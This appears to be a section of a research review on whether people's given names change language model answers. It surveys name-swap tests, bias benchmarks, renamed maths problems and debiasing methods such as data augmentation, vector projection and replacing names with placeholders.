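Ming and colleagues examined whether GPT-4o would, for example, give an English name when the correct answer was a Japanese one. It mostly did not, since the names in its wrong answers came from much the same mix of origins as the correct names. The gaps in accuracy between groups could reflect how well known the people are or how hard the questions about them are. A classifier also assigned each name's origin, and it was right only about 80% of the time when choosing among 12 groups.

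There is some evidence of a gender gap too. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, cite a 2024 study by Rhue and colleagues in which models such as GPT-3.5 made up information more often when prompts were about women. Pelosio and colleagues themselves replaced nationalities in BBQ with typical given names, but they compared accuracy between models rather than between groups of names.

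Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, made the most direct comparison, testing 29 models. In a typical prompt, they told the model that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked whether it is true that he might be there. They used Indian, Russian, Japanese, African, German, French and American names, with the letters X and Y as a neutral baseline. The name doesn't change the logic, so it shouldn't affect accuracy.

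In 23 of the 29 models, no group of names scored more than 4.7 points above or below the letters. The gap between men's and women's names averaged 0.6 points. With one extreme model left out, the published figures for every origin average within about 1.1 points of the letters. French names did worst and Russian names best, while American and African names were 0.3 points apart. These results show no sign of a general penalty for names from outside the West. Liu, Xiong and Schütze found similarly small differences in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), where English-language accuracy typically stayed within about one point across names from five origins.

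Equal accuracy is more informative for some of these models than for others. Hasan and colleagues found that many of the 29 mostly answered "yes" or mostly answered "no" whatever the question, and if a model's answer doesn't depend on the question, changing the name won't affect it either. The best evidence comes from Gemma 4 31B, which had the highest accuracy, at 81.8 percent. Its score for each origin was within half a point of its score with letters. Claude Opus 4.7 varied more, from the same score as with letters for French names to 4.8 points higher for Russian names.

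The models had to answer "yes" or "no" in one study and give a fact, such as a country's official language, in the other. They did not have to choose between two named people in either study, so a preference for one name over another was less likely to cause a mistake.

DeepSeek-R1 7B, which the researchers ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, was the most extreme case. It scored 13.5 points lower with Indian names than with letters, and 34.1 points lower with Japanese names. But when it gave a clear answer, its accuracy was similar for every origin, between 51 and 57 percent, which is close to guessing. The gaps arose because it failed to answer 46 percent of the questions with Indian names and 87 percent of those with Japanese names, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Counting only the questions it answered would have hidden most of the difference in how often people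 with those names got an answer.

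## Whether current models still respond to names

The experiments that first linked given names to changed answers mostly used models such as BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to select their answers from the words of a passage. Today, people mostly ask questions of much larger general-purpose models that write out their answers. Findings about RoBERTa may not apply to these newer models.

A limited search of research papers found no repetition of the 2020 surname and name-swap tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Repeating them would be fairly easy. Even the surname test would work on any open-weight model, because anyone running one can see its next-word probabilities. Without these tests, it is unclear whether a current model would still follow "Donald" with "Trump" when someone introduces a best friend, or choose Hillary as the owner of an email server.

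Newer models can infer a social group from a name. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared three language models with seven older tools for guessing gender or race from names. In a sample of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had high accuracy but labelled only half of the voters. This partly explains its accuracy, since an older tool was more accurate than Haiku when it too labelled only the half it was most confident about. These results come from asking models to classify names, so they don't show that a name affects a model's answers to other questions.

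### Asking for a fact through a named person

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can still recall a fact when the question is framed around a named person. To ask for a country's official language, they wrote that the person was travelling there on business and had to fill in government forms, then asked which official language that person should use. The name links the two sentences, but the correct answer does not depend on it.

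Researchers tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1,742 facts of nine kinds, in five languages. Asking through a person generally lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell a lot on questions about capitals but hardly changed on questions about continents. The larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than the smaller ones.

For the main test, the researchers wanted names that no model could associate with anything, so they had ChatGPT invent some and kept only those that never occurred in several very large collections of text. They then replaced these with 50 common names from each language, half women's and half men's. Accuracy rose for some combinations of model and language and fell for others, so familiar names did not consistently help or hurt.

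In a further test, Liu and colleagues put names from all five languages, written in the Latin alphabet, into the English questions. Across the nine models, the published scores average 77.8 percent for Japanese names, 77.7 for English, 77.6 for Korean, 77.5 for Chinese and 77.2 for Arabic. Arabic names scored lowest or tied for lowest in six of the nine models, but they were never more than 1.1 points behind English names. They conclude that recall depends mainly on the surrounding text and that a name's origin has no systematic effect.

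That reading of the averages is fair, but they could hide an effect on one kind of question. For example, a Japanese name might make a model more likely to answer "Japanese" when the question is about a language. If this lowered the score on one of the nine kinds of fact by 5 points, and each kind counted equally, the overall score would fall by only about half a point. The models were also fairly small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and each question involved only one named person, so there was nobody to confuse that person with.

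### Choosing between two names

Bhetwal and colleagues asked models to choose between two given names without providing a passage that settled the answer. They used 30 sentences with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which name fitted best. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the United States in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the comparisons paired names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half paired a man's name with a woman's from the same decade.

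The researchers put the two names in random order. All the models favored whichever name came first, by factors of about 2.5 to 22. When two names are otherwise similar, a factor of 2.5 means a model picks the first about 71 percent of the time, and a factor of 22 means it does so about 96 percent of the time.

The table shows this factor for each model, along with the estimated effects of four traits on a logarithmic scale. A positive effect means the model was more likely to pick the second name when that name had more of the trait than the first.

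| Model | Preference for first option | Male | Older | Popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 22.1 times | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5 times | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 times | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 times | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 times | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

All five models leaned away from men's names and towards popular ones, although Llama's preference for popular names was tiny. The effect of race was less consistent, with three models leaning towards white names and two leaning very slightly away from them. The paper's general statement that models prefer white names therefore does not hold for all five.

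The preference for older names may be partly justified. Several of the sentences mention a 45th birthday, a retirement account or a 20th school reunion, which fit a person with a name from the 1980s much better than one with a name from the 2010s. A set with more sentences about starting high school might have produced the opposite preference. Other results look more like stereotypes. For instance, the sentence about a recent fight with a spouse drew more women's names than the average sentence.

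The evidence that token count plays no role is thin. The researchers plotted the average number of tokens against how often the models chose a name, saw no clear trend, and left token count out of their statistical analysis. All the names were also popular, so the test probably included few that tokenizers split into many pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei, who compared single-token names with split ones, found internal differences in some newer models, but these did not reliably affect the output.

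The paper is also unclear about which models it tested. Its abstract mentions six. Its description of the experiment lists five, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but its results table replaces those two with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Five models with 60,000 responses each would account for the total of 300,000. On either list, the models date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that small models of that generation had preferences among names when nothing else determined the answer, but it provides no direct evidence about the largest current models or about questions whose answers are in a given passage.

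### New names in maths problems

A school maths problem supplies everything needed for the answer, and it often involves named people. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each to see how much a model's score varied across versions of the test. They changed only the names in one experiment, only the numbers in another, and both in a third.

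Changing the numbers tended to lower the scores. When only the names changed, a model's score on the original problems was usually close to the middle of its scores on the new versions, so the new names did little harm on average. But scores still varied across the 50 versions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so one that ignored names should have scored the same on every version. The new names therefore changed some answers, with gains and losses roughly cancelling out. However, the changes covered places, foods and currencies as well as people's names.

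Some of the larger drops in that study, from changing names and numbers together, were due to chance or harder arithmetic rather than fragile reading. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in half of those eight.

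In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested larger and more recent models by changing only the names in problems. They made five new versions of each of 225 problems, in nine languages, with names that native speakers chose. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of English problems each one solved.

| Model | Original problems | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
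| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 91.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.9 | 97.2 | 93.9 |

Changing the names made very little difference compared with changing the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 0.7 points, or between one and two problems out of 225. In English, eight of the 12 models lost points and four gained, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 4.4.

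Oddly, all 12 models did worse with new names in Japanese, by 2.1 to 6.1 points, but better in Chinese, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. Such different models all moved in the same direction within each language, so the cause may be the questions. For example, a new Japanese name might make a sentence ambiguous, or a new Chinese name might replace an awkward transliteration of an English one. The names in this study also include those of cities, mountains, cats and dragons, so this result, like the earlier one, does not isolate the effect of people's names.

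Stable scores on these problems are also weaker evidence of careful reading than they appear, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and a model may have seen the problems in training. Changing Janet to another name doesn't change the numerical answer, so a model that had memorised the answer would still get it right. Changing the numbers would make the memorised answer wrong, and doing so did lower scores.

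### Bias benchmarks and users' names

Developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published BBQ scores for some of their general-purpose models. These scores can show whether a model tends to give stereotyped answers, but an overall score is a poor guide to how the model treats given names. If a model were 10 points less accurate on the 25 templates that isolate given names and no worse on the rest, its average over all 325 would fall by less than one point. Such a loss would be visible only if the developer reported the templates with names separately.

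A high score on the short passages may also mean only that a model has learned to decline to guess. This is an improvement for users, but if the model still associates women's names with nursing, that could affect its answers when it has to choose, as in the fill-in-the-blank test.

Other studies change the name of the user. Chatbots often have access to this name through a profile, an email signature or stored memories of past conversations. Nayeem and Rafiei list Eloundou and colleagues (2025) and Pawar and colleagues (2025) among the papers that report name-related differences in chatbot conversations, personalisation or hiring advice. Eloundou and colleagues study "first-person fairness", or fairness towards the user rather than towards someone the text describes.

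Differences in how a chatbot responds to users with different names are harder to judge than a wrong answer about a passage. A chatbot might reasonably choose a different example or greeting for a different user, but a question about a passage, such as who missed the train, has the same answer whoever asks it. Changing the user's name is also a less direct test of reading, because the name is not part of the passage and the model doesn't need to keep track of it.

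*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) nevertheless reports that answers became worse when prompts contained cues about the user's identity. The models had the relevant facts whichever identity the prompt suggested, so the problem arose when they produced the answer. The experiments covered 18 social identities, but identity cues are not always names. Results from one kind of cue may not carry over to another, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that conclusions depend on the cue.

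### Better readers that know about more people

As models improve, names could plausibly affect their answers either less or more. A model that is better at reading comprehension gives the right answer a larger lead over the alternatives, so a small shift caused by a name is less likely to change the outcome. But a larger training text also covers more people, so the model could associate more names with particular people. The same model might develop richer associations with names while those associations affect its answers less.

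The most relevant evidence comes from *MemoReason*, by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026). They took 100 texts about well-known subjects, mostly the openings of Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every text, replacing people, places, organisations, numbers and dates with invented ones while keeping the structure. A model that relied only on the text should do equally well on the original and fictitious versions, but all nine models they tested, including the five in the table, did worse on the fictitious ones.

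| Model | Accuracy on real texts | Accuracy on fictitious texts | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 |

The third column gives some support to the first argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered far more questions about unfamiliar things correctly than the smaller models did. But the advantage of familiar material did not shrink as models improved. Sonnet 4.6 lost more points on unfamiliar material than Llama 3.1 8B did, and its error rate rose from 4.3 to 7.7 percent. Increasing the reasoning effort did not remove the gap either, at least in GPT-OSS 20B, which the researchers ran at three levels.

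Most of this loss may have little to do with names, since numbers and dates changed too. Tighidet and colleagues therefore tested three models on 400 questions whose answers stayed the same, changing only the names in the texts. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points. Its reasoning version lost 1.3 points and Qwen3.5 35B lost 1.7, both small enough to be due to chance. Some of the names were of places and organisations, so the effect of people's names alone could be smaller.

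They also checked whether familiar names make a model ignore the text. They kept the real names but changed the numbers and dates, so that a text about a famous subject contradicted what the model had learned. If the name triggered a memory that overrode the text, the model should have given the old fact. In four models, including Sonnet 4.6, the share of wrong answers that repeated the old fact was only 2 to 3 percent when averaged across questions. But this average counts a question that a model never got wrong as zero, which lowers the figure for accurate models. Based on the published numbers, up to about 28 percent of Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers could be old facts, which would still leave most of its errors with another cause.

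A stronger model's score can also fall more when names change. In the mock-politeness test from *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, renaming the characters lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score by nearly 10 points and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's by less than 4. The scenes come from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama, so the larger model may remember the plot and use the names to retrieve it, which would fit the second argument. But the smaller model's score also had less room to fall, because it was only 36.2 percent with the original names, and guessing would score 25 percent or more on these multiple-choice questions.

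How much a model can recall about someone also depends on the form of the name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 13 models on questions that referred to the same person or thing in different ways. Small spelling changes usually made little difference, but alternative names and abbreviations more often changed whether the answer was right. Larger models were often more consistent. If larger models recognise people from more forms of their names, they might also identify someone more often from a given name alone, such as "Hillary", but the comparison did not test given names separately.

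None of these tests used a story about an invented person who shares a famous person's given name. Still, they suggest that a strong current model will usually follow a passage that states the answer outright, whatever the name. They provide much less evidence about passages that require inference, like the one about the email server, where a model's richer associations with a name could still affect its answer.

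## Whether training can remove the effect

If a name affects a model's answers because of something the model learned, different training might correct it. Researchers have tried changing the training questions, balancing the names in them, editing the model's vectors and hiding names from the model. The results are also evidence about the cause, since a remedy aimed at one cause should have little effect if another is responsible.

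### Practising on other questions

Shwartz and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large flipped on 9.8 percent of name pairs after fine-tuning on SQuAD, but on 2.5 percent after fine-tuning on Winogrande, a set of sentences with a gap that the model fills by choosing between two options. They also trained some versions first on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from exams.

| Training of RoBERTa-large | Score on templates | Flip rate | Flip rate on the five most affected templates | Pairs wrong in both orders |
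|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.2% | 9.8% | 31.2% | about 13% |
| RACE, then SQuAD | 87.9% | 7.7% | 33.8% | about 8% |
| Winogrande | 90.5% | 2.5% | 12.7% | about 8% |
| RACE, then Winogrande | 96.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | about 4% |

The last column is an estimate, the error rate minus half the flip rate.

Winogrande contains many names that don't refer to anyone in particular, and Shwartz and colleagues speculate that this helped the model stop linking names to known people. If so, the result supports the famous-person explanation. The model trained on RACE and then SQuAD was wrong in both orders about as often as the Winogrande model but flipped three times as often, so better reading alone does not explain the Winogrande model's lower flip rate.

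However, the researchers also changed the format of the test for the Winogrande models. They turned the question about the email server into a statement, with a gap for the name, that someone "is more likely to use a personal server for their email". A SQuAD model has to find the answer among all the words of the passage, whereas a Winogrande model only has to choose between two names. This easier format could itself reduce flips. Rewriting Winogrande's sentences as SQuAD-style questions and fine-tuning on those would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training data.

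The RACE comparison keeps the format the same. Training on RACE before SQuAD lowered the average flip rate from 9.8 to 7.7 percent but raised the rate on the five most affected templates from 31.2 to 33.8 percent. If all 26 templates count equally, the rate on the other 21 fell from about 4.7 to 1.5 percent. RACE therefore reduced flips only where they were already uncommon, although the five most affected templates may differ between the two models.

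The paper's abstract says that more training on different text may reduce the bias, and calls this a "silver lining." That fits the Winogrande models, where adding RACE almost eliminated flips. It also fits the SQuAD models on average, but not in the worst cases. Hillary's flip rate fell from 34.6 to 17.1 percent, but Hillary was still the most affected name. Meghan, Lindsey and Donald were also in the top five, and all four names belong to people who were often in the news. The remaining flips therefore fit the famous-person explanation slightly better than the original ones did.

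### Balancing the names in the training questions

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training examples with the names changed, so that no name goes with any particular kind of answer. An and Rudinger applied it to the 33,410 training questions in Social IQa. They put random names from their test groups into the copies so that each race or ethnicity, gender and token count was equally common, which made the training set 16 times as large as the original.

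After training on the enlarged set, BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 60 percent. The membership test could still distinguish the groups of names by the model's errors. Too little training is unlikely to explain this result, because one pass through the enlarged set contains eight times as many examples as the two passes in the original experiment.

An and Rudinger reasoned that balanced names should have largely solved the problem if it came from fine-tuning, so its source must be pretraining. Their introduction attributes the bias "primarily" to pretraining, while their results section says only that pretraining contributes. The weaker claim has good support. In the original *SODAPOP* study, the test names did not occur in Social IQa's training questions at all, so fine-tuning could not have taught BERT anything about those names directly. (It could still have taught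 BERT something about Jennifer that carried over to other women's names.)

The stronger claim does not follow, because augmentation could have made the differences much smaller without changing the result of the membership test. Suppose the word "violent" misleads a model 4 percent of the time for one group's names and 3 percent for another's, and augmentation changes these rates to 3.51 and 3.49 percent. The gap has shrunk by 98 percent, but if names within each group hardly vary, the test will still separate the groups perfectly. The copies also kept the original wrong answers, so they gave the model little training in rejecting the generated wrong answers that the test uses. Augmentation also does not change the tokenizer, which still splits "Nichelle" into pieces.

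A similar method worked much better on a chatbot. Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, had two copies of BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, talk to each other after one gave its name. They used a classifier to guess from the conversation whether the name was a woman's or a man's, and measured how far its accuracy exceeded 50 percent. To reduce this figure, they trained the model further on its own conversations, with the speaker's name replaced at random.

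The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percentage points above 50. In the last column, the speaker opened with a description containing a word such as "woman" or "man" instead of a name.

| Version of BlenderBot | Speaker gives a name | Speaker gives a description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | 2.92 |
| Further training, names unchanged | 1.10 | 2.47 |
| Further training, names scrambled | 0.15 | 2.32 |
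| Further training, with a penalty for words the model overuses with one gender | 0.34 | 1.26 |

Scrambling removed nearly all of the measured effect of names, which was already small. It reduced the effect of descriptions little more than the further training alone did. This suggests that scrambling broke the link between names and gender but left most of the model's associations with gender in place. Penalising the overused words reduced the effect of descriptions more.

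The success with BlenderBot shows that training after pretraining can greatly weaken an association with names, at least in conversation. It may have worked better than the Social IQa experiment because the training text contained the behaviour that Smith and Williams wanted to even out. Their measure is also less sensitive. Another of their measures, of how much word choice differed between women's and men's names, fell by about two-thirds, so a test for any consistent difference might still have found one.

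### Removing a group from the model's vectors

Instead of relying on new examples, some methods try to delete information about gender or race from the model. An and colleagues tested four debiasing methods on BERT, two of which edit its vectors. The first, iterative nullspace projection, trains a simple classifier to predict, say, gender from a vector **x**. If the classifier relies on a direction **w**, the method removes the part of **x** that lies along it:

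**x**′ = **x** − [(**w**·**x**) / (**w**·**w**)] **w**

With **x** = (3, 2) and **w** = (1, 0), the result is (0, 2), so the first number no longer carries information. The method then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeats the process. SentenceDebias also subtracts a "bias" direction, which it estimates from sentences containing words associated with each group.

The other two methods retrain the language model. Dropout switches off more of the network at random during training, which discourages it from relying on any one association. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training text with certain words swapped, here normally words such as "he" and "she" rather than names.

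An and colleagues then repeated their clustering test, in which a score of 0.5 means that the group cannot be inferred from the model's errors. The first two rows of the table use the version of each method aimed at gender, and the last two use the version aimed at race. Dropout has only one version.

| Groups compared | Original BERT | Nullspace projection | SentenceDebias | Dropout | Augmentation |
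|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American women and men | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| African American women and men | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| European American and African American women | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| European American and African American men | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

None of the methods made the racial groups harder to tell apart. Only augmentation clearly reduced the separation between European American women's and men's names, to 0.88, which is still far from 0.5. Nullspace projection made African American women's and men's names much easier to separate, the opposite of its purpose. SentenceDebias left all 16 comparisons in the full results unchanged to two decimal places.

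An and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nullspace projection reduced racial bias to some extent, because some negative words no longer stood out for African American women's names. Their word lists give little support for this. The same five words, including "dead" and "violent", had the largest relative differences before and after projection. "Wary" and "college" left the top 15, while "angry" and "animal" entered it. Dropout, by contrast, removed "dead" and "violent" from the top 15, though the groups remained just as separable.

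These failures may mean that the association with race is spread too widely through the model for such methods to remove. They are also consistent with the explanation based on unfamiliar names, because even a method that deleted every trace of race would leave any differences in rarity and token count, and those differences could maintain the clusters.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically White name. The model's approval decisions showed no racial bias, but the average difference between its vectors for the two kinds of application grew through nearly all its layers.

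To test whether this difference could matter, they multiplied it by a factor of 5 to 40 and added it to the vectors at a chosen layer. At the sensitive middle layers, shifting the vectors in one direction reversed almost all decisions, while shifting them in the other had little effect. The effective direction in Qwen2.5 was opposite to that in Gemma. Comparing names within each racial group suggested that differences in tokens did not explain the signal.

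Tripathy and Buckmann infer that training models to follow instructions and avoid biased answers suppresses such associations without removing them. They show that information linked to race remains and that a decision can depend on it. But even their smallest push was five times the average natural difference, so the experiment does not show that names sway ordinary decisions. Suppression may be enough for someone applying for a loan if it lasts, but it may be fragile, because the researchers brought back a consistent bias by adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer.

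### Learning to read around a name

Training has made a clearer difference on quiz questions with renamed answers. Yan and colleagues pretrained SpanBERT for 8,000 more steps, in which it had to restore hidden names of people, places and organisations from the surrounding text. They also tried hiding ordinary tokens, whole words or longer stretches of text, to see whether any extra pretraining would be enough.

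On TriviaQA, hiding names raised the score from 63.1 to 65.9 percent with names from outside lists, and from 51.9 to 55.5 percent with random strings. On SearchQA, the score with outside names rose from 57.9 to 59.3 percent. Some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance, and scores on SQuAD fell slightly. Hiding ordinary tokens instead lowered SpanBERT's score with random strings by 3.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.7 on SearchQA, so the benefit of hiding names did not come simply from more training. This supports the view that the effect is partly due to unfamiliarity with names, and that models can learn to rely more on context.

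Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, got larger gains on the same renamed questions by changing the fine-tuning. One method replaced names in the training examples with random names of the same kind. Their own method replaced the vector of each token in a name with a random mixture of that vector and its three nearest neighbours. Instead of Bill Gates, for example, the model received something between Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos.

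| Training of SpanBERT for TriviaQA | Original names | Names from outside lists | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.1 | 63.1 | 16.0 |
| Extra pretraining with hidden names | 79.6 | 65.9 | 13.7 |
| Special tokens in place of names | 75.7 | 62.9 | 12.8 |
| Random names in fine-tuning | 76.4 | 70.8 | 5.6 |
| Random and blurred names in fine-tuning | 77.0 | 72.2 | 4.8 |

Random names alone recovered 7.7 of the 16 points. Blurring added only 1.4 more, which is within the variation between training runs. The score with the original names fell by 2 to 3 points, presumably because the model stopped using knowledge about famous people that had helped when a passage lacked the answer.

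The first and fourth rows used the same pretrained model, so ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA must have encouraged much of the reliance on particular names. An and Rudinger's conclusion about pretraining therefore does not apply to every effect of names. Pretraining may teach the model that Jack Higgins wrote novels, while fine-tuning determines whether the model answers from that knowledge instead of from the passage.

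### Replacing names before the model reads them

Changing the prompt would be cheaper than retraining the model, but *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, tested two prompt changes and neither reduced gender bias. A more drastic option is to remove the names. A program could replace "Karen" with "Person 1" in "Karen missed the last train home", pass the text to the model, and put "Karen" back into the answer.

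If the program replaces names with numbers in the order people appear, swapping Karen and Nancy leaves the model's input unchanged. A model that always gives its most probable answer will then give the same answer after the swap, whether fame, a stereotype or spelling had caused the difference, though it can still misread the passage.

The program has to find every name before it can replace them, and it may miss more names from some groups, as CoreNLP did with Black women's names in the test by Mishra and colleagues. If the program missed Lashandra but replaced Karen, the model would have to choose between "Lashandra" and "Person 1", which might introduce a new bias.

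Labels also remove information that a reader needs. In a story about Karen and Kevin, "she" probably means Karen, but if numbered labels replace the names, it could mean either person. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of this kind with GPT-3.5 on a related task, identifying how two named people or things in a text are connected. In their example, the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" makes him a visitor, but the model answered "founder". Unexplained placeholders stopped the model from giving remembered answers, but its F1 score was only 37.9, compared with 71.8 when the placeholders came with a definition.

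The definition lists the original name and two similar ones as possible meanings of the placeholder. This indicates the kind of person or thing without identifying which one. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on reading comprehension, using passages in which a random name had replaced the true answer. With the method and no special instructions, GPT-3.5 gave the answer in the passage 20.5 percentage points more often than with the best alternative prompt.

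Labels may help strong current models little when the text determines the answer, since names barely affected the best model's accuracy in the test by Hasan and colleagues. Labels could help more when the text leaves the model free to prefer one answer over another, as in the fill-in-the-blank test by Bhetwal and colleagues.

Replacing the name cannot work when the question depends on who someone is, as with the birth years of Adam Smith and Bessie Smith. Names can matter in conversation too. Smith and Williams trained their chatbot to make no assumptions based on names, but they acknowledge that some people may feel this erases part of their identity, and suggest that users should ideally be able to choose.
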